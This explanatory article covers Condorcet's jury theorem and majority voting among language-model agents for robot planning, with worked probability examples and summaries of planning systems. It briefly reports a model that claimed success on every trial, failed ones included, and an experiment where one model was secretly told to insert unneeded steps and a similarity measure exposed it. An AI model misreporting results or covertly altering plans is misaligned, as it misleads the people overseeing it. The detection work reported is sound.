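# Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Voting Among Language-Model Agents in Robot Planning

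## Why put a robot's plan to a vote among language models?

According to Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, a group's majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, as long as the voters err independently and each is right more often than wrong. Some robot designers now rely on this effect. They put one question to several large language models, or to one model several times, and the robot acts on the answer that gets the most votes.

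When someone asks a kitchen robot to warm up a bowl of soup, the robot's software could first ask a panel of language models whether the bowl may go into the microwave. The right answer is yes for a microwave-safe plastic bowl and no for a metal one, and a robot that acts on a wrong yes may ruin the microwave or start a fire. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar scene, in which a person says "place the bowl in the microwave" while a metal bowl and a plastic one stand on the counter. The robot in that paper asks a human whenever the language model's confidence leaves more than one option open, whereas the soup robot asks more language models.

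### Why the same question gets different answers

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on huge amounts of text. *Large language model-based task planning for service robots* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic form of this training, in which the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. To produce an answer, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, software picks one token and appends it to the text, and the network runs again. An LLM generates a robot's plan the same way, one token at a time. Current models also take in images, but they are still called language models.

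The pick is usually a weighted lottery. *Temperature* is the setting that controls how strongly the lottery favours the high scores. If token *i* has the score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, then the probability of drawing that token, in the standard form that *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives, is

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the model is answering the question about the bowl and can choose only between two tokens, "no" with a score of 2 and "yes" with a score of 1. It draws "no" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, that share approaches 100%. So for a one-token answer, temperature changes how often the less likely answer appears, but not which answer is more likely. When the model writes several sentences of reasoning first, however, every token is a draw, and a small difference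 early on can lead to a different conclusion.

Answers can differ even at a temperature of zero. Servers handle many requests in one batch, and the other requests in the batch can slightly alter the scores. Successive requests may also go to different processors. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) measured how much results varied between runs with OpenAI's GPT-5, which does not let users set the temperature. The success rate was close to 96% in each of three runs on the same 43 software requirements, but for 10 of those requirements the number of valid test cases changed from run to run.

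This variation makes it possible to hold a vote with a single model. An *agent* is an LLM, or a separate run of one, that produces an answer or plan and casts a vote. (Elsewhere the word often means any program that pursues a task on its own.) A *panel* is the set of agents whose answers the robot's software combines, and the *base model* is the trained model that an agent runs on. Five agents may run on five base models from five companies. They may also share one base model, one prompt and one description of the kitchen, in which case their answers differ only by chance. This is the simplest panel to build. In a *majority vote*, an answer needs more than half of the votes to win. In a *plurality vote*, the most frequent answer wins even if it has fewer. The two rules always give the same result for a yes-or-no question and an odd number of agents.

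### From camera image to movement

In many systems, the agents receive a text description of the scene instead of an image. A camera photographs the counter, and a detection program turns the image into a few lines of text, perhaps "grey plastic bowl with soup, on the counter; microwave, door closed". The software adds the person's instruction and some examples of good plans, and the LLM replies with a *plan*, an ordered list of actions for the robot: open the microwave, pick up the bowl, put it inside, close the door, start the heating. A controller then converts each step into joint movements.

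Systems differ in the middle of this chain. In Ren and colleagues' system, the LLM writes four candidate next steps, the software adds a fifth option for "none of these", and a low-level module carries out the chosen step. *From Language to Action* (Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues, 2026) gives an LLM a small set of tools, including Look-Around, Move-To, Grab and Place. Each tool returns a line of text that reports success or failure, so the LLM can revise the plan while the robot is carrying it out.

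A *vision-language-action model* turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, without a written plan. Shaji and colleagues class such models as reactive and unable to deliberate, and suggest that an LLM planner might one day use them as skills. An LLM's success depends heavily on how it controls the robot. In tests on earlier models, Anthropic found that LLMs mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a controller that engineers had already trained.

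Because so many steps are involved, "the robot got it right" can mean several things. A *correct decision* is a right answer to one question, such as ruling that a metal bowl may not go in the microwave. A *correct plan* is a list of actions that would fulfil the instruction if the robot carried them all out. The agents may rightly reject the metal bowl and still produce a plan that uses a plastic one but leaves out opening the microwave door. A *completed task* means that the soup is warm and nothing has broken. Even a correct plan does not guarantee this, because the gripper may slip.

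The early kitchen robot in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) made this distinction when choosing from a list of short skills, such as "pick up the sponge". For each skill, an LLM supplied the probability that it was a sensible next step, and a separately trained function supplied the probability that the robot could complete it from where it stood. The software multiplied the two and chose the skill with the highest product. If picking up the bowl has a 0.9 chance of being the right step and a 0.7 chance of succeeding, the product is 0.63. Better advice about what to do can raise the first number to at most 1, and therefore the product to at most 0.7.

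Planning can go wrong even when the physical part is easy, and the planner may still report success. Shaji and colleagues ran their robot in a simulator where an object sticks to the arm once the arm comes close enough. The first task was to put a mug, a box and a cube into a cupboard, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 completed it in all 84 of its runs. The second was to swap the mug and the cube, which takes some forethought because the arm holds only one object at a time, so one of the two has to be set down somewhere else first. GPT-4.1 completed the swap in 44.4% of 81 runs and DeepSeek V3.1 in 75.5% of 306, but DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in every trial, including those it failed. For that reason the experimenters judged success by the state of the simulated room. It makes sense to judge a panel the same way, by checking in the kitchen whether the soup got warm, since the agents' own reports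 are poor evidence of it.

### How voting over LLM answers began

Voting among answers from a single LLM dates from March 2022. Researchers had recently begun to prompt models to write out their reasoning before the answer. The usual method took the most likely token at every step, which produced one line of reasoning and one answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) instead sampled 40 outputs from the same model and kept the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%.

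Their explanation rested on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, should tend to reach the same answer, while faulty ones should reach different answers. Voting therefore can't help a model that never reasons correctly. The smallest model in the study, UL2-20B, scored 0% on a task of joining the last letters of words, and it still scored 0% with 40 votes. The method also needs answers from a fixed set so that software can count them, which limits its use for robots. Software can count answers like "Yes" and "18", but not a page of instructions for a robot arm, at least without some way to tell when two plans agree.

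Wang and colleagues called their method a "self-ensemble" because it combines several answers from one model, whereas an ordinary ensemble combines separately trained models. Two years later, in *More Agents Is All You Need*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sent the same query to a model up to 40 times and counted each reply as the vote of one "agent". Meta's Llama2-13B rose from 35% to 59% on GSM8K, beating the 54% scored by a single run of Llama2-70B, a model about five times its size. The agents in each of these panels shared one base model, so the improvement had to come from differences between its replies.

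Li and colleagues also tested how the gain from voting changes with difficulty, by giving GPT-3.5-Turbo sums of products and widening the range of the numbers. The gain grew at first, was largest with numbers up to 100 or 200, and shrank again with numbers up to 400, where the problems were probably beyond the model's ability.

Both results came from older models. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) notes that a model which solves 98% of a standard mathematics test in one pass needs only one sample for most problems. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested the same model with and without a written chain of reasoning. Going from one sample to eight appeared to help three times as much without the reasoning. A model that reasons is wrong less often, so voting has fewer errors to correct, and its remaining errors are more concentrated, which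 makes them harder to outvote. The study does not claim that this concentration measurably reduced the benefit of voting in its data. The large gains of 2022 and 2024 came from models that were often wrong in scattered ways, and it would be rash to expect the same gains from a current model on an easy question.

### How reliable LLM-driven robots are now

Robots, by contrast, still fail often. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested LLMs on ten household and light industrial tasks using a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting and layout. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. Anthropic's Claude Fable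 5.2 succeeded in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

The average combines very different results across tasks. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, which accounts for 30 of its 61 successes. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. On the other six tasks, Astra succeeded in 31 of 60 episodes. Some tasks require a little thought before any movement. In the chess task, for example, the model has to find a checkmate in one move and then place the piece with a robot hand. Other tasks require hardly any. No panel is needed to work out that a dish belongs in the dishwasher rack, yet the models that Artificial Analysis tested put only five dishes there in a combined 90 episodes.

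Results on physical robots are lower but rising quickly. According to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the robotics company XDOF let GPT-6.2 Astra control a real two-armed robot on 16 manipulation tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Its average success rate was 41.2%, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the same tasks two months earlier. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that evaluates robot models, ranks LLMs first and second in its index, ahead of every system designed for robot control. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the best system reached a success rate of at least 80% on a quarter of the tasks in August 2026 and on 43% by November. It still fell below 80% on more than half of the tasks, and few people would accept that success rate for a task such as carrying hot liquids.

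Failure rates of this size make a vote attractive. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for engineers, states the simplest case for one: if a model reasons correctly with a probability above one half, a majority vote over independent samples approaches 100% accuracy as the number of samples grows. Astra's success rate of 61 in 100 does not establish that this condition is met, because it counts completed tasks, whereas a panel votes on a decision or a plan. It also averages over tasks that Astra always completed and one that it never did. Five agents with the same base model, reading the same line of text about the same bowl, may not amount to five independent samples either. Voting also has drawbacks. Token use grows in proportion to the number of agents, as Li and colleagues note, and *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on MIT's website, lists the delay between commands among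 the present limits of robots that LLMs control. Under what conditions, then, does one more agent make the robot more reliable?

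## What does Condorcet's jury theorem prove?

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, stated a version of the theorem in 1785, with courts and assemblies in mind. In his model, *n* voters choose between two options, exactly one of which is correct. The number *n* is odd, so one option always gets a majority. Every voter has the same probability *p* of picking the correct option, called the voter's *competence*. The votes are independent, so finding out that one voter is right does not change the chance that another is. The theorem proves that if *p* is greater than 1/2 but less than 1, the majority becomes more likely to be right each time two voters join, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as *n* grows.

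The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares such votes to tosses of a single coin biased towards the truth. The more tosses, the more likely it is that most come up true.

Whether a bowl may go into the microwave is a question of the form the theorem requires, because it has two possible answers and the bowl's material determines which is correct, whatever the agents reply. Suppose for now that the soup robot's agents also meet Condorcet's other conditions, and that each is right with probability 0.8.

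### From one agent to seven

A panel of three is right when all three agents are right or when exactly two are. The probability that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. Exactly two can be right in three ways, depending on which agent errs, and each way has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, for a total of 0.384. The panel is therefore right with a probability of 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, so the risk of a wrong answer falls from 20% to 10.4%.

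For any odd *n*, the same count gives the binomial formula

$$P(n) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* agents are right, and the sum runs over every possible majority.

| Competence *p* | 1 agent | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.967 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.710 |
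| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.290 |

A majority vote of seven agents, each with a competence of 0.8, is wrong about once in 30 questions. If each has a competence of 0.6, the vote is wrong more than once in four questions, and it takes 17 such agents to match a single agent with a competence of 0.8. At 0.4, the vote is wrong more often than one such agent alone, and each added pair of agents increases the error rate.

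Under Condorcet's conditions, majority voting is also the best way to combine the votes. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, justifies it as the rule that picks the answer that makes the observed votes most likely. Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, prove that no other rule errs less often when both answers are equally likely beforehand.

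### When two more agents change the result

To see why the majority improves, suppose that *n* agents have voted and two more now join. The newcomers can change the result only if the first *n* agents split as evenly as an odd number allows. Let *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 be the smallest number of votes that makes a majority. The newcomers rescue a wrong result if exactly *k* − 1 of the first *n* agents are right and both newcomers are right. They spoil a correct result if exactly *k* of the first *n* are right and both newcomers are wrong. The probabilities are

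$$\text{rescue: } \binom{n}{k-1} p^{k-1}(1-p)^{k} \cdot p^2 \qquad \text{spoil: } \binom{n}{k} p^{k}(1-p)^{k-1} \cdot (1-p)^2$$

The two binomial coefficients are equal, because choosing *k* − 1 agents out of 2*k* − 1 leaves exactly *k* over. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives the net gain:

$$P(n+2) - P(n) = (2p-1)\binom{n}{\frac{n+1}{2}}\big(p(1-p)\big)^{\frac{n+1}{2}}$$

For any *p* strictly between 0 and 1, only the factor 2*p* − 1 can be zero or negative. It is positive when *p* is above 1/2, which proves that the panel improves with every added pair. It is zero when *p* is 1/2 and negative when *p* is below 1/2, as in the last two rows of the table.

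Increasing the number of agents from three to five, each with a competence of 0.8, raises the probability of a correct majority from 0.896 to 0.942. The two added agents correct a wrong majority in 6.1% of decisions and overturn a correct one in 1.5%. In the other 92%, the robot does what it would have done with three agents.

The gains also shrink as the panel grows, with each added pair of agents contributing less than 4*p*(1 − *p*) times as much as the pair before it. At a competence of 0.8 that factor is 0.64, and the first three pairs add 9.6, 4.6 and 2.5 percentage points. At 0.6 the factor is 0.96, and the gains start smaller but shrink more slowly, at 4.8, 3.5 and 2.8 points. Going from one agent to three adds (2*p* − 1)*p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is about 0.79, so a competence of 0.8 is close to the best case for a panel of three. Adding two agents gains less than two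 points when each agent is right 98% of the time, and half a point when each is right 51% of the time. In Li and colleagues' arithmetic test, voting similarly helped most at middling difficulty.

### How large a panel needs to be

The law of large numbers gives the quickest proof that a very large panel is almost always right. As the number of independent votes grows, the share of correct votes approaches *p*. If *p* is 0.6, that share ends up near 60%, and the chance that it falls to half or below shrinks towards zero. Shteingart and colleagues also prove this by adding up the gains in accuracy from each successive pair of agents. The infinite sum is exactly 1 − *p*. At a competence of 0.8, the gains of 0.096, 0.046, 0.025 and so on add up to 0.2, so the panel's accuracy approaches 1.

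Neither argument gives the size of panel that a designer needs. For that there is a bound that follows from an inequality of the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, which limits how likely an average of independent results is to fall short of its expected value by a given amount. A majority fails only if the share of correct votes falls short of *p* by at least *p* − 1/2, so for *p* above 1/2

$$P(n) \ge 1 - e^{-2n\left(p-\frac{1}{2}\right)^2}$$

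*Debate or Vote* (2025) proves this bound for a majority of independent LLM agents. *Odds Law* (2026) adds that when *p* is below 1/2, the probability that the majority is right is at most $e^{-2n(1/2-p)^2}$, which goes to zero as *n* grows.

Hoeffding's bound overstates the number of agents needed. At a competence of 0.8, it requires 27 agents for 99% reliability, while the exact formula requires 13. Chebyshev's inequality, an older tool that Shteingart and colleagues use, requires 179. Hoeffding's bound is useful because its exponent contains the square of an agent's margin over one half, so halving that margin quadruples the number of agents the bound requires. For the same reliability at a competence of 0.6, the bound requires 231 agents and the exact formula about 130. At 0.51, the exact number is about 13,500.

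Majority voting improves reliability only a little when the panel is small and its agents are barely better than chance. A robot that has to answer quickly might ask five agents or perhaps 20. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that reliability converges quickly even when the voters are only slightly competent, which is a fair description of a national electorate but not of a panel that size.

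### Even panels and narrow votes

An even number of agents can tie. *More, better or different?* (2024) notes that the results for odd groups carry over to even ones if a fair coin breaks ties. But adding a fourth agent to a group of three then leaves the group's accuracy unchanged. The fourth agent can affect the result only by turning a 2–1 vote into a 2–2 tie. With probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*)², two of the first three agents are right and the fourth is wrong, and the coin toss then makes a correct result wrong half the time. With the same probability, one of the first three is right and so is the fourth, and the coin toss then corrects a wrong result half the time. The two effects cancel for every value of *p*. When *p* is 0.8, four agents are right with probability 0.819 by outright majority and 0.077 by a coin toss after a tie, for a total of 0.896, the same as for three agents.

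The same cancellation happens at every even number of agents, so two are no more reliable than one, and six no more reliable than five. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives a reliability of 0.938 for 14 voters with a competence of 0.7, and the binomial formula gives the same figure for 13. Under this rule, a designer can save money by running three agents instead of four without losing reliability.

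These figures describe a panel before it votes. Once the votes are in, what counts is the margin *d*, the difference between the two totals. If neither answer was more likely beforehand, the majority is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^d}$$

In the example with 14 voters, a vote of 8 to 6 lowers the probability from 0.938 to 0.845. For three agents with a competence of 0.8, a unanimous answer is right 98.5% of the time, but a 2–1 majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as one agent alone, because two opposing votes cancel out. The vote splits 2–1 in 48% of cases, and in those cases the robot gains no confidence from querying three agents instead of one.

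### Condorcet's essay and its readers

Condorcet published these results in the *Essay on the Application of Analysis to the Probability of Majority Decisions*. In *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai*, Urken counts it among the most cited and least read works on voting. It runs to 495 pages, and the first 191 are an introduction for readers with or without mathematics. Condorcet wrote *v* (for *vérité*, truth) where modern authors write *p*, and *e* (for *erreur*) for 1 − *p*. The essay already contains the growth formula, and Condorcet added up its terms to show that the probability approaches 1. But the proof is no longer common knowledge. Shteingart and colleagues could not find a compact one in the standard handbooks of machine learning, and they cite a paper that calls the recursive formula "unpublished".

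Condorcet also considered stricter rules than a simple majority. If a decision requires two thirds of the votes, a very large group almost always reaches a correct decision when *v* is above 2/3. When *v* is between 1/2 and 2/3, the group almost always reaches no decision, because the share of correct votes settles near *v*, below the threshold. A robot that acts only on a two-thirds vote would hardly ever act if its panel were very large and had a competence of 0.6.

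Condorcet also did not think that real voters were equal and independent. According to Urken, the fourth part of the essay considers voters who differ in their chances of being right, influence one another or act in bad faith. Urken also reports that Condorcet repeatedly ranked the voters' competence above every other feature of a voting system. The table supports this for small panels, where raising competence from 0.6 to 0.8 improves accuracy as much as adding 16 agents.

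The theorem was largely forgotten after Condorcet's death until the economist Duncan Black rediscovered it in 1958. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Black rejected the idea that elections have a correct outcome apart from what people want, and the philosopher John Rawls later doubted that votes could be independent enough. The political scientist Bernard Grofman seems to have coined the name "Condorcet jury theorem" in 1975. Rawls's doubt applies fully to agents voting on a kitchen robot's plan, but Black's objection has little force there because whether a bowl is metal doesn't depend on how anyone votes.

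### Better, but not almost certain

Condorcet's theorem concludes that larger groups are more reliable and that huge groups are practically infallible. In *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter, Dietrich and Spiekermann accept the first conclusion but want the second "taken off the agenda". The mathematics is sound, but they object to Condorcet's premises. Voters usually judge from the same evidence, which is sometimes misleading. A voter may be right on most questions and still be wrong most of the time on a question where the evidence is misleading. On such a question all the voters tend to err together, and adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

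An example shows how this can make one conclusion fail while the other holds. Suppose that on nine tasks in ten the soup robot's text describes the bowl correctly, and each agent is right with probability 7/8. On the tenth task the detection program has mistaken a metal bowl for a plastic one, and each agent is right with probability 1/8. Given the text, the agents err independently. Averaged over all tasks, each agent's competence is 0.8, as in the first row of the table. But a majority of three agents is right 86.6% of the time instead of 89.6%, a majority of five 88.7% instead of 94.2%, and a majority of seven 89.5% instead of 96.7%. The panel's accuracy still improves with every two agents added, but it can never exceed 90%, the share of tasks on which the text is correct.

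*Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) proves a theorem in which large groups are more reliable than small ones but still fallible. It assumes that competence varies from task to task and exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls below one half by the same amount. This condition is much weaker than Condorcet's. As the group grows, the majority's probability of being right approaches one on tasks where the evidence favours the truth, and one half on tasks where it favours neither answer.

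The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the evidence may not determine the answer. If the line of text reads "grey bowl" without naming the material, no number of agents can recover it. The entry allows one possible exception, where each new voter brings new, independent evidence, such as many chemists each running a separate experiment on the same liquid. Even then, the liquid's acidity might spoil every test. Agents that all read one line of text from one camera are far from this case, because each new agent only interprets the same evidence again.

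The ceiling matters even at the panel sizes most designers will use, which are too small for the limit to matter. In the example above, a panel of seven is wrong on 10.5% of tasks, about three times the 3.3% that the binomial formula predicts for the same average competence. A designer who measures an agent's average success and reads the panel's reliability off the table can therefore greatly underestimate the error rate with as few as seven agents.

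### What the theorem takes for granted

Karge (2025), in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, lists five assumptions behind the original theorem: the voters are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, they are independent, each votes for exactly one option, and there are only two options. For a robot with a panel of LLM agents, these and a few unstated ones come down to the following:

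- There are two possible answers. A question about a bowl has two, but five agents that each write a plan may produce five different plans and no majority.
- Every agent has the same competence, above one half, on the question at hand. An average over many tasks can hide some on which the agents are usually wrong, and the agents may recognise plastic more reliably than metal.
- The agents err independently. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), which checks a version of Hoeffding's bound for AI workers, points out that no proof can supply this premise. Whoever applies the theorem decides to model the errors that way, and only measurement can tell whether the decision was right.
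- An agent's competence stays the same as the panel grows. That may fail if the agents read one another's answers before they vote.
- Both kinds of mistake count the same, although a wrong yes about the bowl can do far more harm than a wrong no.
- A correct decision is all that matters, although the plan or the gripper may still fail.

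## How can agents vote on plans rather than on yes-or-no questions?

Condorcet's theorem covers questions with two possible answers, but each agent on a panel may write a different plan. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended the theorem to plurality votes over any number of options, exactly one of which is correct. If the agents err independently, as Condorcet's theorem also requires, and each is more likely to vote for the correct option than for any single wrong one, the correct option is more likely to win than any other. Its chance of winning approaches 1 as the panel grows.

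A panel can therefore choose correctly even when each agent's competence is below one half. Suppose the soup robot's agents have to pick the one microwave-safe bowl out of three, and each agent picks it with probability 0.4 and each of the other two with probability 0.3. In a very large panel, about 40% of the votes go to the safe bowl and 30% to each of the others, so the safe bowl wins even though most of the votes are wrong.

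The proof takes each possible vote count in which a wrong bowl wins and swaps that bowl's total with the safe bowl's. The swapped count is always more likely than the original. For example, if the wrong bowl has three votes and the safe one has one, the reverse result is (0.4/0.3)² ≈ 1.8 times as likely. Adding up all such pairs shows that the safe bowl wins more often than the wrong one. By the law of large numbers, the safe bowl's chance of winning approaches 1 as the panel grows.

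Small panels gain little from this. With ties broken at random, three of these agents pick the safe bowl 42% of the time and five pick it 45% of the time. List and Goodin calculate that 51 voters choose correctly 66.6% of the time, counting ties as failures. If the voters rank all three options and award three, two and one points (the Borda count), the figure rises to 76.0%. The Borda figure depends on how they derive the rankings from the voting probabilities.

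More wrong options can also help, because they can split the incorrect votes. When 51 voters each have a competence of 0.51 and there is one wrong option, the correct option wins 55.7% of the time. With two wrong options that divide the errors almost equally, it wins 97.2% of the time. Wang and colleagues relied on this effect when they assumed that faulty lines of reasoning reach different answers.

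### Good plans can split the vote

With plans, it is often the correct answers that scatter. Suppose someone asks the robot to warm the soup and fetch a spoon, and ten agents write these plans:

| Plan | Actions in order | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Spoon first | fetch spoon, open door, put bowl in, close door, start heating | 2 |
| Spoon before heating | open door, put bowl in, close door, fetch spoon, start heating | 2 |
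| Spoon last | open door, put bowl in, close door, start heating, fetch spoon | 2 |
| Door left open | open door, put bowl in, start heating, fetch spoon | 4 |

Six of the ten agents have written plans that work, but the faulty plan wins the plurality vote. Adding agents makes this outcome more likely. If each agent writes the faulty plan with probability 0.4 and each good plan with probability 0.2, the faulty plan wins 45% of the time in a panel of three, 51% in a panel of five and more than 90% in a panel of 51. List and Goodin's theorem is still true, but it assumes a single correct option, whereas here several plans work and the most likely plan is faulty.

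If the software counted the three good plans as one answer, that answer would have a probability of 0.6. The faulty plan would then win only 32% of the time in a panel of five, and less often in larger panels. The number of harmless variations grows quickly with the length of a task, since a robot can run five unrelated errands in 120 different orders. A designer who wants to count votes on plans therefore needs some way to decide when two plans amount to the same thing, or at least how close they are. (A designer can also skip the counting and let a verifier select a plan.)

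### Voting on what the instruction requires

One solution is for agents to vote on what an instruction requires before anyone writes a plan. *SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), from Purdue University, uses this approach and accepts any plan that meets the requirement. To make requirements comparable, a language model translates each instruction into linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as F for "eventually" and G for "always". For example, "Head to Walmart and then CVS" becomes F(Walmart & F CVS), which means that the robot is at Walmart at some point and at CVS then or later.

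The vote has three stages:

1. A model explains and paraphrases the instruction 20 times, because people can phrase the same order of events in many ways.
2. A second model, which the team trained on 22,662 pairs of commands and formulas, writes ten formulas for each paraphrase. This gives 200 votes.
3. A program called Spot sorts the formulas into groups with the same logical meaning, and the largest group wins. "Always outside room C" (G¬C) and "not eventually in room C" (¬F C) look different but land in the same group.

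The winning formula then constrains the planner. Each time the planner proposes an action, a program checks whether the robot could still satisfy the formula afterwards. If it couldn't, the program sets that action's probability to zero and the planner chooses again. For the soup, the formula could require the door to be closed when heating starts and a spoon at some point. The program would then allow all three good plans and block the one with the open door.

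Wu and colleagues tested the translations on commands for a simulated drone that visits rooms and a simulated arm that sorts blocks, with up to five constraints per task. With voting, the share of correct translations rose from 88.4% to 98.0% for the drone and from 87.4% to 95.2% for the arm. On two older collections of simpler commands, accuracy rose from 92.7% to 96.6% and from 91.0% to 96.0%. Some of the gain may come from the paraphrases rather than counting votes.

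The complete system wrote plans that obeyed the command in 95.2% of drone tasks and 93.6% of arm tasks, while GPT-4 alone did so in 37.6% and 30.8%. Without the check on each action, the system's rates fell to 80.8% and 69.6%. The experiments did not test the complete system without voting, so they do not show how much voting contributed to its success.

Wu and colleagues justify the vote with Condorcet's reasoning, because their model translates correctly more than half the time. If the model had an independent 88.4% chance of being right each time, on every command, a vote among 200 translations would almost never give the wrong result. The 2% of drone commands that voting still gets wrong are presumably ones that the model usually mistranslates. A wrong formula is also harmful in this design, because the check then forces the robot to follow the wrong instruction exactly.

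### Merging plans that start the same way

Equivalence voting requires an instruction that can be expressed in logic and a model that has learned to translate it. *Vote-Tree-Planner* (Zhang, Li and Yuan, 2025) instead compares the plans themselves, using only the order of their actions. The system first asks GPT-3.5 for 30 plans and breaks them into a set of distinct commands, such as "open microwave". It then asks the model 20 more times to build a plan from those commands.

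The software merges the 20 plans into a tree. Plans that begin with the same commands share a branch until they differ, and the software counts how many plans pass through each point as that point's votes. The robot starts at the root and at each fork takes the branch with the most votes. If a command fails, it tries the branch with the next most votes, and if none is left, it backs up to an earlier fork.

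In the soup example, eight of the ten plans begin by opening the door and two by fetching the spoon, so the robot opens the door. The same eight plans then put the bowl in. After that, four close the door and four start heating. The tree combines the votes of two good plans, which produces a tie where they would otherwise have lost, but it drops the votes for "Spoon first" at the first fork. If the tie is broken in favor of heating, the robot can still recover if the microwave won't start with its door open, because the robot then takes the other branch and closes the door.

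Zhang and colleagues tested this on household tasks in VirtualHome, a simulated home. The new planner completed 43% of the tasks, compared with 34% for Prog-Prompt, an earlier planner that writes plans as program code, and 28% for Tree-Planner, which merges plans into a tree but has an LLM choose the branch. The Tree-Planner figure comes from its original paper. When the robot could recover from failed commands, the new planner completed 48%.

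The most informative comparison used the same trees with and without the votes. Choosing branches at random succeeded 33% of the time, about the same as Prog-Prompt, and following the votes succeeded 43% of the time. So the ten-point gain seems to come from the vote and not from the second round of planning. However, GPT-3.5 is an old model, and most tasks failed even with the votes.

### Choosing the plan most like the others

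A third approach gives plans partial credit when they agree only in part. *Decentralized Intent-Based Multi-Robot Task Planner with LLM Oracles on Hyperledger Fabric* (Keramat, Salimi and Westerlund, 2026) proposes it for factories that don't want to depend on one AI company, which might steer the robots to its own advantage. Four models from four companies each write a plan, and the software picks the plan that most resembles the others.

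To measure resemblance, the software finds the *longest common subsequence* (LCS) of two plans, which is the longest list of actions that appear in both in the same order, with or without other actions in between. It then divides the length of that list by the length of the longer plan:

$$\text{similarity}(A,B) = \frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(A,B)|}{\max(|A|,|B|)}$$

"Spoon first" and "Spoon last" both contain *open door, put bowl in, close door, start heating* in that order. Fetching the spoon comes first in one plan and last in the other, so it can't be part of this common subsequence. The subsequence has four actions and each plan has five, so the similarity is 4/5 = 0.8. "Door left open" has only four actions, all of which appear in "Spoon last" in the same order, so those two plans also have a similarity of 0.8.

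A plan's score is the sum of its similarities to all the plans in the panel, including itself. For the ten soup plans, "Spoon last" scores 2 × 1 for the two identical copies, 4 × 0.8 for the other good plans and 4 × 0.8 for the faulty ones, a total of 8.4. "Door left open" scores 4 × 1 + 2 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 8.0. The other two plans score 7.6 each. A good plan wins with two votes out of ten because its similarity to the other good plans adds to its score.

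It wins narrowly. The formula doesn't account for how a microwave works, so it treats forgetting to close the door as no worse than fetching the spoon at a different time. If more than half of the agents had left the door open, with the rest divided equally among the good plans, the faulty plan would have won here too.

Keramat and colleagues multiply each score by the model's reputation, the average of its earlier scores. For their test they wrote SkillChain-RTD, a set of 30 requests for three factory robots with nine skills among them, such as grasping, painting and scanning a code. They secretly instructed one of the four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to add an unnecessary photograph to its plans. The altered plans got clearly lower LCS scores, and the model's reputation fell during the test. Scores from two common text-comparison methods, one based on meaning and one on word counts, barely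 changed because these methods largely ignore order.

The experiment shows that the measure can expose one dishonest model among four, but not that it solves vote splitting, because Keramat and colleagues chose the robots and skills so that every request would have a single correct plan. They report similarities and reputations but not how often the selected plan was right, and no real robot carried out the plans. Agents gain reputation here by agreeing with each other, so an agent that is right when the other three share a mistake loses reputation.

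### Voting on whole plans or on single steps

Agents can also vote on one step at a time. Near the start of a task, only two or three actions may be sensible, so agreement is easier to reach and to count. But combining the most popular parts of several plans can produce a plan that no agent proposed.

Suppose the robot has to carry soup, bread and salad on a tray with room for two dishes. Three agents each write a workable plan that puts two dishes on the tray and leaves one for a second trip, but each leaves a different dish behind. If the software counts votes for each dish separately, each dish gets two votes to one for going on the tray, so the resulting plan puts all three on a tray that holds two.

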